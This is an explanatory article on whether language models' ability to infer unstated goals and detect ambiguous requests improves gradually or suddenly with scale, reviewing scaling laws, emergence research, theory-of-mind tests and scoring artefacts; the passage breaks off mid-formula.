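# Do Language Models Learn to Infer Intended Goals Gradually or Suddenly as They Scale?

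## What is being measured, and what "scale" means

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies turn them into assistants that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks online. People leave out much of what they mean when they instruct these assistants, as they do with each other, so the assistant has to infer the rest. As developers have built bigger models, many abilities have improved, some gradually and others, at least on the published graphs, suddenly. Researchers have not settled which pattern fits the ability to infer unstated goals. The question matters for safety because developers can see a gradual improvement coming, while a sudden one may reach users before anyone has tested for it.

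### One request, three abilities

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test collection with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, gives the example of a dog owner who asks, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose is per kilogram of body weight, so a 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, but the owner has not mentioned the dog's weight. This request is underspecified, meaning that it omits information needed to do the task as intended.

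Intent inference means working out what a person wants done when the words or examples do not fully say it. The owner presumably wants the number of milligrams for one dose, not an essay on steroids. If she mentioned a 30 kg Labrador earlier in the conversation, a model that is good at intent inference connects the two remarks and answers 150 mg. Ambiguity detection means recognising that a request has more than one reasonable reading or lacks needed information. If the conversation never gives the dog's weight, this means recognising that no single number is right. Clarification seeking is the next step, in which the model asks how much the dog weighs instead of guessing or refusing.

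A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It may detect the gap but send the owner back to the vet instead of asking. It may also end every reply with a question and sometimes ask the right one without having detected anything. The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure of progress on its own, because a model that asks fewer may have become better at using the context or just more willing to guess. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) does not separate these abilities. It counts any reply that holds back from a direct answer as an abstention, whether the reply is a request for the weight, a caveat or "I don't know". This is a reasonable test of ambiguity detection, but a model could get a perfect score without ever asking a question.

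The owner's question makes the task clear, which is to multiply a dose by a weight, but it lacks an input. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this situation from one in which the task itself is unclear. Its example of an ambiguous input is the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The task, finding out whom "her" refers to, is clear, but the sentence does not contain the answer. For ambiguous tasks, the paper introduces a test called AmbiBench. A model sees a sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" with a label, X or Y, and has to label the next sentence. The label might mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor place, and a single example fits both rules. Only a clear instruction or further examples can show which rule the person intended.

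If the owner had written "Can you sort out my dog's prednisone?", the task would also have been ambiguous, because she might want a dose, a repeat order or a set of reminders. Kirichenko and colleagues make a similar distinction between underspecified context and underspecified intent. A model that scores well on one won't necessarily score well on the other. Noticing that a calculation is missing a value seems to be a narrower skill than inferring what someone wants, and the two may well improve along different curves.

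### What grows when a model "scales"

In the older research, scale means one of three quantities. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens, which are words and pieces of words. C is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that C is roughly 6ND, because training on one token takes about six operations per parameter.

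The order of models on a graph can depend on which of these quantities the graph uses. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two models trained with the same amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion but was trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the exam-style questions in a benchmark called MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, so if scale means parameters, the ability declined with scale between these two models. Meta later trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, compared with 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, so the Llama model is far to the left of Chinchilla on a graph of parameters but to the right of it on a graph of compute.

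Two further kinds of scale have become important since. One is the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desirable outputs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. The other is inference compute, which a model uses when it responds to a user, for instance to write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from inference compute and from training after the text-prediction stage, rather than from larger models alone. A study that compares only parameter counts can therefore miss much of what changed between generations of assistants.

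### A law for the average

The case for expecting gradual improvement starts from pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting text. For each token the error is the logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so confident correct predictions cost almost nothing and confident wrong ones cost a lot. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. When data is plentiful, the form that Hoffmann and colleagues gave the law reduces to

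L(N) = E + A/N^a

Here L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. E cannot be zero because a human writer could continue almost any text in several ways, as Arora and Goyal explain in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). The constant A sets the scale of the extra loss due to limited model size, and the exponent a sets how fast that extra loss shrinks as the model grows. When data is limited, the formula includes a similar term for D.

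Van Duijn and colleagues give fitted values of E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4 and a ≈ 0.34. With these, the penalty is about 0.35 for a model with a billion parameters, 0.16 for ten billion and 0.07 for a hundred billion. Each tenfold increase in size divides the penalty by 2.2, with no jump at any value of N. The law is a fit to experiments, with no deeper guarantee that it holds. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's forecasts got worse as the difference in compute grew between the runs used to fit it and the runs being forecast.

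Even a law that predicted L perfectly would not predict whether a model notices that the dog's weight is missing. One reason is that L is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on spotting such a gap, and that a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens by 5, an enormous improvement. The average would fall by only 0.00005, so the ability could go from absent to excellent without visibly changing the loss curve.

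Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how a smooth average could consist entirely of jumps. They assume that predicting text draws on many separate skills, that a model has either learned a given skill or has not, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. They also assume that the frequency of the k-th skill falls as a power of k. The loss that remains after a model learns n skills is then the summed frequency of the skills still missing, which shrinks as a power of n. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the loss follows the familiar power law in N.

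"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes small networks trained on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, at its own point, while their average error fell smoothly. Results from real language models were more mixed. Across models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes, as it would if several skills contributed. Intent inference probably draws on many skills, among them vocabulary, everyday knowledge and a sense of why people ask things. If models learn each of these at a different size, intent inference would tend to improve gradually. This is only a guess, because nobody has counted the skills involved.

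*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) reports the same masking within a single training run, where breakthroughs on small groups of similar examples are frequent but hidden because the overall loss combines everything into one number.

Loss carries some information about abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data. But this correspondence only matches models that already exist, so a forecaster can't use it to predict the loss at which a model will start to notice missing weights. Ganguli and colleagues described this combination of predictable loss on a broad range of text and unpredictable specific capabilities in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022).

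### Smooth, abrupt and predictable

"Smooth" and "abrupt" describe whether a curve rises suddenly. "Predictable" describes whether someone could have forecast the curve from smaller models. Discussions of emergence often conflate the two, but an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats suddenness and unpredictability separately. Three curves show why the distinction is needed.

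Pre-training loss is the easy measure to forecast. It falls gradually as model size increases, so a forecaster can predict most of the curve for larger models from the results for smaller ones.

Khatri and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and plotted the share of problems solved against compute. Their results fit an S-shape, with slow progress at first, then a sharp climb, then a ceiling. From a given starting score, three numbers determine the curve: the height of the ceiling, the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and the steepness of the climb. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and forecast the next 50,000. The measured scores followed the forecast closely, so a curve with a steep section can be predictable, within limits. The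 fit left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, before the data settled into a pattern, and much of the climb had already happened by the halfway point, which made the forecast easier than predicting the start of the climb. Similar fits in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and varied more in coding and planning.

The last curve has no sudden jump but is still hard to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared two sets of experiments that both included CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. As the loss fell, scores followed a clean trend in one set but changed direction in the other. The experiments differed in details that few forecasters would have considered, such as the number of answer choices. The researchers also re-examined 46 tasks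 from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), in which Gadre and colleagues had successfully forecast average accuracy across tasks but found individual tasks much noisier. Only 18 of the 46 improved smoothly and predictably. Some of the others showed sudden breakthroughs, while the rest got worse with scale, went up and down, or showed no trend. Showing that intent inference improves without jumps would therefore not be enough to show that it can be forecast.

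### Stages of training, and what a model does unprompted

Developers build an assistant in stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, produces a base model. Given the dog question, a base model may well follow it with a second question or a reply from a pet forum, because either could plausibly come next.

Post-training covers everything after that. It typically starts with training on examples of instructions and good answers, then on human preferences between answers, and ends with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Each step can make a model of any size more or less likely to ask a clarifying question.

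A reasoning model is one trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. The extra text gives it room to detect that a weight is missing. But it learns largely from problems that have an answer, which may teach it to give one even when a problem has none.

Capability is what a model can do when prompted, and propensity is what it tends to do by default. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often when given a carefully written system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation). The prompt did not change the models themselves, so at least part of their earlier failure to abstain was due to propensity. A curve of default behaviour can therefore jump because a developer changed the training, even if capability stayed the same.

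Researchers explain the curves in three ways. Some say the ability to infer goals is emergent by the 2022 definition, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so it appears at a threshold of scale. Critics of that view say the underlying skill grows steadily and all-or-nothing scoring makes the growth look like a jump. Others attribute the curves mostly to post-training, though Tamkin and colleagues found on AmbiBench that neither size nor human feedback was enough alone.

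## The view that the ability appears at a threshold

Researchers who hold the threshold view expect the ability to infer intent to improve suddenly as models grow. Suppose a developer tests five models of increasing size on whether they can tell which of two dogs an owner is asking about. The four smaller models are right half the time, no better than guessing, and the fifth is right 85% of the time. The developer would have had no reason to expect this jump from the first four results. Since 2022, these researchers have had graphs in which dozens of other abilities seem to improve in the same way.

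### The 2022 graphs

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Wei and colleagues collected published test results. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new problem, and the model answers without further training. They plotted each model's score against its training compute. On these graphs, an emergent ability appears as a row of points at the level of random guessing, followed by one or more points far above it.

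One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations. On MMLU, an exam benchmark, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

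The example closest to ambiguity detection is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or its training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 training operations. This is probably the best argument for taking thresholds seriously, because the lack of improvement in smaller models had led the people who knew GPT-3 best to look for a cause other than scale.

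The graphs have few points, though. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the compute, so the graphs don't show whether the score jumped or rose steadily between the two. Wei and colleagues also thought that better training data might lower the thresholds. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, but pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests.

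"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also reports thresholds for training methods. In one experiment it cites, instruction tuning (further training on many tasks phrased as instructions) made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only models trained with about 10^23 operations. Another team soon got the benefit from smaller models with a different design, so the threshold did not hold for all model designs.

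### A threshold in loss instead of size

Parameter count is a poor measure for locating a fixed threshold, since a smaller model trained on more text, such as Chinchilla, can outperform a larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore proposed locating thresholds by pre-training loss instead. They define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

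In one study, researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved during training on 12 tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, the three models fell on the same curve, so a small model after long training did about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. On eight tasks, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and school maths problems in each language), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. A further 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens of training text, stayed close to chance on the same four tasks.

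If a score of zero stands for random guessing, Du and colleagues' description of an emergent task is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the threshold, and f increases as the loss L decreases. For a fixed amount of data, combining this with the scaling law L(N) = E + A/N^a gives the size that a model must exceed to beat chance:

N* = (A / (η − E))^(1/a)

N* grows quickly as η approaches the minimum loss E. With an exponent a of 0.34, halving the gap between η and E multiplies the required size by about 7.7. Two abilities with slightly different loss thresholds could therefore appear at very different model sizes.

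Critics of emergence blame the scoring rule for such jumps, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that give partial credit. The first, the probability that a model gives to the right option, also began to rise only below a certain loss. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but to no better than 0.75, which a model can score without any knowledge of the answers by giving each of four options 25%. A model that always puts 70% on option A and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02, so it could improve its score just by spreading its probabilities evenly.

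This is good evidence for a real threshold on those two exams, although Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the maths problems. It is better evidence that the ability starts at a certain point than that it improves suddenly from there. Scores rose gradually once they were above chance, so a developer who tested often enough would see the ability begin well before it became strong.

None of the 12 tasks measures intent inference. The nearest are probably WinoGrande and its Chinese counterpart, which test whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and scores on both improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four threshold tasks are harder. If so, pronoun resolution may improve smoothly while harder inferences about what someone wants appear only once loss falls below some threshold. The 2.2 figure does not help locate that threshold for other models,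 because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

### Tracking what someone believes

What a person wants often depends on what she knows. Suppose the dog's owner asks for this evening's dose, but an earlier message from her husband shows that he has already given it. The helpful answer is to tell her so, which requires the model to infer that she doesn't know. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind, and they often test it in children with stories about false beliefs.

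*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 models on 40 newly written tasks of this kind. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what is really in the bag and another about what Sam tells a friend she has found. Each task also had three control stories in which the character would know the truth, for instance because Sam had opened the bag, and second versions of all four stories with details such as the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model passed a task only if it got all 16 completions right.

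| Model | Date | Parameters | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3 models | May 2020 | up to 6.7 billion | 0% |
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | January 2022 | 175 billion (estimate) | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 175 billion (estimate) | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 175 billion (estimate) | 20% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | unknown | 75% |

GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children had in earlier studies, and Kosinski raised the possibility that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously as models learned language. However, the results are weak evidence for a threshold of scale, and Kosinski described the progress as gradual. The three models in the middle of the table have the same estimated size, so something other than parameter count raised the score from 5% to 20%. The pass rule also makes the rise in scores steeper, since a model with an independent 90% chance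 of getting each completion right would pass fewer than one task in five.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) responded to an early version of these results by making small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that she believes it is full of chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave 99% for the basket, although Mark had moved it. An extra space between two sentences changed one of the model's answers.

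Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that a few chosen failures do not show how often a model fails, and that GPT-3.5 might have failed because it misunderstood transparency, not belief.

After Ullman's criticism, Kosinski revised the stories and added the controls. GPT-3-davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 20%, while GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%, which widened the gap between them from five points to 55. Ullman's objection therefore counts against the early claims for GPT-3.5, but in a way it helps the threshold view, because the better test shows a larger difference between generations.

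### False beliefs reassessed

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, concluded that the two sides were asking different questions. Most of the favourable studies show that models give the same answers as people, while the altered stories test whether models reach those answers in a similar way. They also warned that an altered story may test skills other than tracking beliefs. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to examine simple associative learning as an alternative explanation, as they would with animals.

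In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues traced one of the failures to a missing inference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both right only about 20% of the time when the container was transparent. Changing "transparent" to "see-through" did not help. Adding that the character looks at the container raised both scores to roughly 40%. When the story also stated that she recognises what is inside, GPT-4 reached 90% and GPT-3.5 reached 54%, slightly above chance. GPT-4 could mostly work out what follows from a character's knowledge, but it had not inferred that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise the contents.

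This suggests how a threshold could arise from ordinary progress. If an answer depends on every step in a chain, the score stays low until a model learns the last one, even if it has been learning the others for a long time. Improvement is gradual when the skills contribute separately, as they seem to for most of the tokens that Michaud and colleagues studied. Requests to an assistant probably include both kinds of task.

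Models that reason before answering are less easily misled by altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that models could not have seen them in training. Anthropic's Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning switched on and 7 with it off. All the models tested, including GPT-5, did badly on stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away but leaves it in plain sight. The researchers think that reasoning made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of ability.

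Companies rarely publish the size or training data of their commercial models, so these studies provide little evidence about scale. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 openly available models. They gave each model stories like the one about John's cat and compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word. In 14 of the models, the probabilities depended on what the character knew. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. That looks gradual, but Trott and colleagues fitted a straight line, which would hide a bend at a threshold. Size was also not the only factor, since the models with the top scores had 13 billion parameters, while the largest had 32 billion.

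In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of models saved during training, which makes a bend in the learning curve easier to see. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest Olmo2 model did not benefit from its extra text. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in pre-training. A threshold in loss would produce this pattern, because a model needs both size and data to reach a low loss, but Rivière and colleagues did not plot the scores against loss.

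Their closer analysis makes the late rise less impressive. The two larger models beat chance on false-belief stories only when the final sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is. When it said where she "looks for" the object, they did worse than chance. The word "thinks" seems to have made them more likely to choose the old location, which is right if the character missed the move and wrong if she saw it. When the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on false-belief stories suddenly rose, its accuracy on stories where the character knew the truth suddenly fell. That model also tended to choose the old location when the sentence said where the person who had moved the object "thinks" it is, much as GPT-3.5 had in Ullman's test.

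*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across model sizes, with larger models doing better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. If the test had included only false-belief stories, this change of bias would have looked like a new ability.

Understanding indirect requests is closer to inferring intent. For example, someone who says the room is cold may want the window closed. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 models identified such requests at least as well as people did. At least one family of large models therefore had this ability by then, but the comparison does not show whether it developed gradually.

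### Inferring a task from examples

People also show what they want by giving examples. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways a model might use them. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned in pre-training. In task learning, it works out a new rule from the examples. The researchers isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". The model could still see that the task was to judge reviews, but it could learn nothing from the pairings. They isolated learning by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that only the pairings revealed the rule.

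Across 16 datasets and three model families, recognition hardly improved with size. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples. On tests of learning, however, small models did about equally badly however many examples they saw, while large ones kept improving as the number rose. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones. The gains from size were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

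The kind of request therefore matters for intent inference. A small model may do reasonably well at sorting a shop's reviews into good and bad, which requires only recognition. But if the shop wants them sorted by a private rule shown only in examples, the model has to learn the rule. AmbiBench, with its animal-or-place labels, mostly requires this kind of learning.

Sometimes the examples in a prompt contradict the usual meanings of their labels. A clinic sorting messages by test result would label "We found an infection" as positive and "All clear" as negative, the reverse of the usual labels for good and bad news. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers flipped the labels in the examples but scored the answers by the original labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%. When they flipped every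 label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the examples. The accuracy of small models changed much less and often did not fall below chance.

The researchers called this an emergent ability of scale, but parameter count does not fully explain it. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to chance accuracy, so they grouped it with the small models. Google's PaLM allows a cleaner comparison because its three sizes were trained on the same data. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance, even at 540 billion parameters. PaLM apparently became more inclined to follow unusual examples as its size increased, and post-training removed that tendency.

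The same researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", and performance on some tasks jumped sharply with scale. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, PaLM was around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On a hate speech task, the jump came between 8 and 62 billion. On easier tasks, such as judging film reviews, even small models could beat chance. As in Du and colleagues' results, whether there was a threshold seems to have depended on how hard the task was.

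Later work supports the general trend but makes it harder to interpret. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirms that larger models more readily follow flipped labels, both with and without instruction tuning, and treats those labels as noise. If the flipped labels are the user's mistakes, a model that follows them has become worse at inferring the user's goal. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) shows that models still usually do worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, so they only partly override the associations they had already learned.

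Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that models do worse where the competition is stronger. They also combined two small models, which together outperformed a model with more than twice the parameters. Because recognition and learning compete, a model could get better at learning new rules while its overall score stays flat, if its recognition declines enough to offset the gain.

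### What the view predicts

The threshold view is easiest to test if the threshold is a level of loss, since there is already strong evidence against a threshold at a fixed number of parameters. Researchers would need a dozen or more base models of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time on the same text. They would also need requests whose meaning is clear from context. For example, an owner mentions a 30 kg Labrador and a 10 kg terrier, says the terrier has just come back from the vet with prednisone at 5 mg/kg, and asks how much to give. The intended answer is 50 mg. In a matching version, the Labrador has been to the vet and the intended answer is 150 mg. A model should get credit only if it gives the intended answer a higher probability than the other answer in both versions.

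If this view is right, models with a high loss will do no better than guessing on these requests, and scores will begin to rise once the loss falls below some value. That value will be the same for large and small models. A threshold is most likely for requests that require making several inferences in a row or learning a new rule from examples, and least likely where recognising a familiar task is enough.

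The threshold view would be wrong about intent inference if the probability of the intended answer rose steadily as loss fell from its highest values, as accuracy did on the pronoun tests. Its loss-based form would also be wrong if large and small models began to beat chance at clearly different losses. If models improved on the terrier version but got worse by the same amount on the Labrador version, the improvement would be a change of bias, like the one in Olmo2, and would not support the view.

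## The view that abruptness comes from the measurement

Critics of the threshold view think that a sudden jump in a score often results from how researchers chose to calculate it. On their account, the models improve gradually, and a developer who scored the same answers differently could have predicted the improvement.

### How a smooth loss becomes a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this case with a short piece of mathematics. They start from a family of models whose loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

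loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. By the definition of loss, the probability of the correct token is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which climbs gradually towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer has k tokens, and that the researcher accepts an answer only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

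accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^k

Suppose each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. The chance of getting one token right rises from 45% to 67% to 82%. The chance of getting five in a row right rises from 2% to 14% to 37%, so the smallest model looks as if it can hardly do the task.

A metric that gives partial credit removes most of this effect. Token edit distance is the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On average it is about k(1 − p), which in this example falls from 2.8 to 1.6 to 0.9.

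Multiple-choice tests can also produce jumps, even when the answer is a single token. A model usually gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability, and no marks otherwise. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% goes from no marks to full marks, although its output has barely changed.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that token errors are not independent. They treat the formula as an approximation, and it produces curves that look much like the published ones.

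### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

The researchers first tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic, one of the best-known examples of emergence. They had four versions of the model, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that all four models gave exactly correct answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

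Four models give only weak evidence that a curve is smooth, though, since the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on some of the graphs. On such an axis, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%, so a large jump can look like steady progress.

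For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to use published results from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score, which is the difference between the best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. High scores occurred under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. On tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jump disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score.

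These counts depend partly on the cutoff, since the analysis counted a combination as emergent only if its score was above 100. Berti and colleagues point out that four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under the other metrics. They add that some jumps may be luck, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give up to 88,000 combinations to search.

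Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that read handwritten digits improved gradually on single digits, but seemed to improve suddenly when scored on whether they got all ten digits in a set right.

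The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump where the underlying error falls smoothly. They cannot show that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts, but they do not claim that all are.

### A request with four missing facts

The same arithmetic applies to intent inference when a task depends on several unstated facts. Suppose the dog's owner writes, "Put the terrier's tablets in my calendar." To do this as she intends, an assistant has to recover four facts from her earlier messages: the terrier's weight, the dose per kilogram, the number of doses a day and the date of the last one. A tester passes the assistant only if it gets all four right. If it recovers each fact independently with probability r, it passes with probability r^4.

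| Chance of recovering each fact (r) | Average facts recovered, out of four | Chance of passing (r^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.66 |

The pass rate stays near zero when r rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but gains 28 percentage points when r rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Real tests use similar rules. HiL-Bench, for example, requires a model to resolve every gap in a task.

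The independence assumption is doubtful. Three of the facts might be in one message from the vet, so a model will recover either all three or none, depending on whether it finds the message. In the extreme case, where a model recovers either all four facts or none, the pass rate is r and the scoring rule causes no distortion. The average number of facts recovered is 4r whether or not the facts are independent. A tester who records both the pass rate and this average can therefore see how much of the steepness comes from the rule.

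The gradual rise of r with model size in the table is also an assumption. If r jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 between two model sizes, the partial-credit column would jump too. To apply the critique to intent inference, researchers would need separate results for each fact.

### Success rates too small to see

When r is 0.2, the assistant passes about one task in 625. On a test of 100 such tasks, it would pass none about 85% of the time, and the model would then appear on the graph to lack the ability. Adding tasks helps, but good ones take a lot of work to write.

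Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* with a method called PassUntil. A model answers the same question repeatedly until it has passed once or twice, or has reached a limit of up to 100,000 attempts. The number of passes divided by the number of attempts estimates its success rate. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

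They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest. Their formula has the same shape as Schaeffer's:

success rate = exp(−c/N^a)

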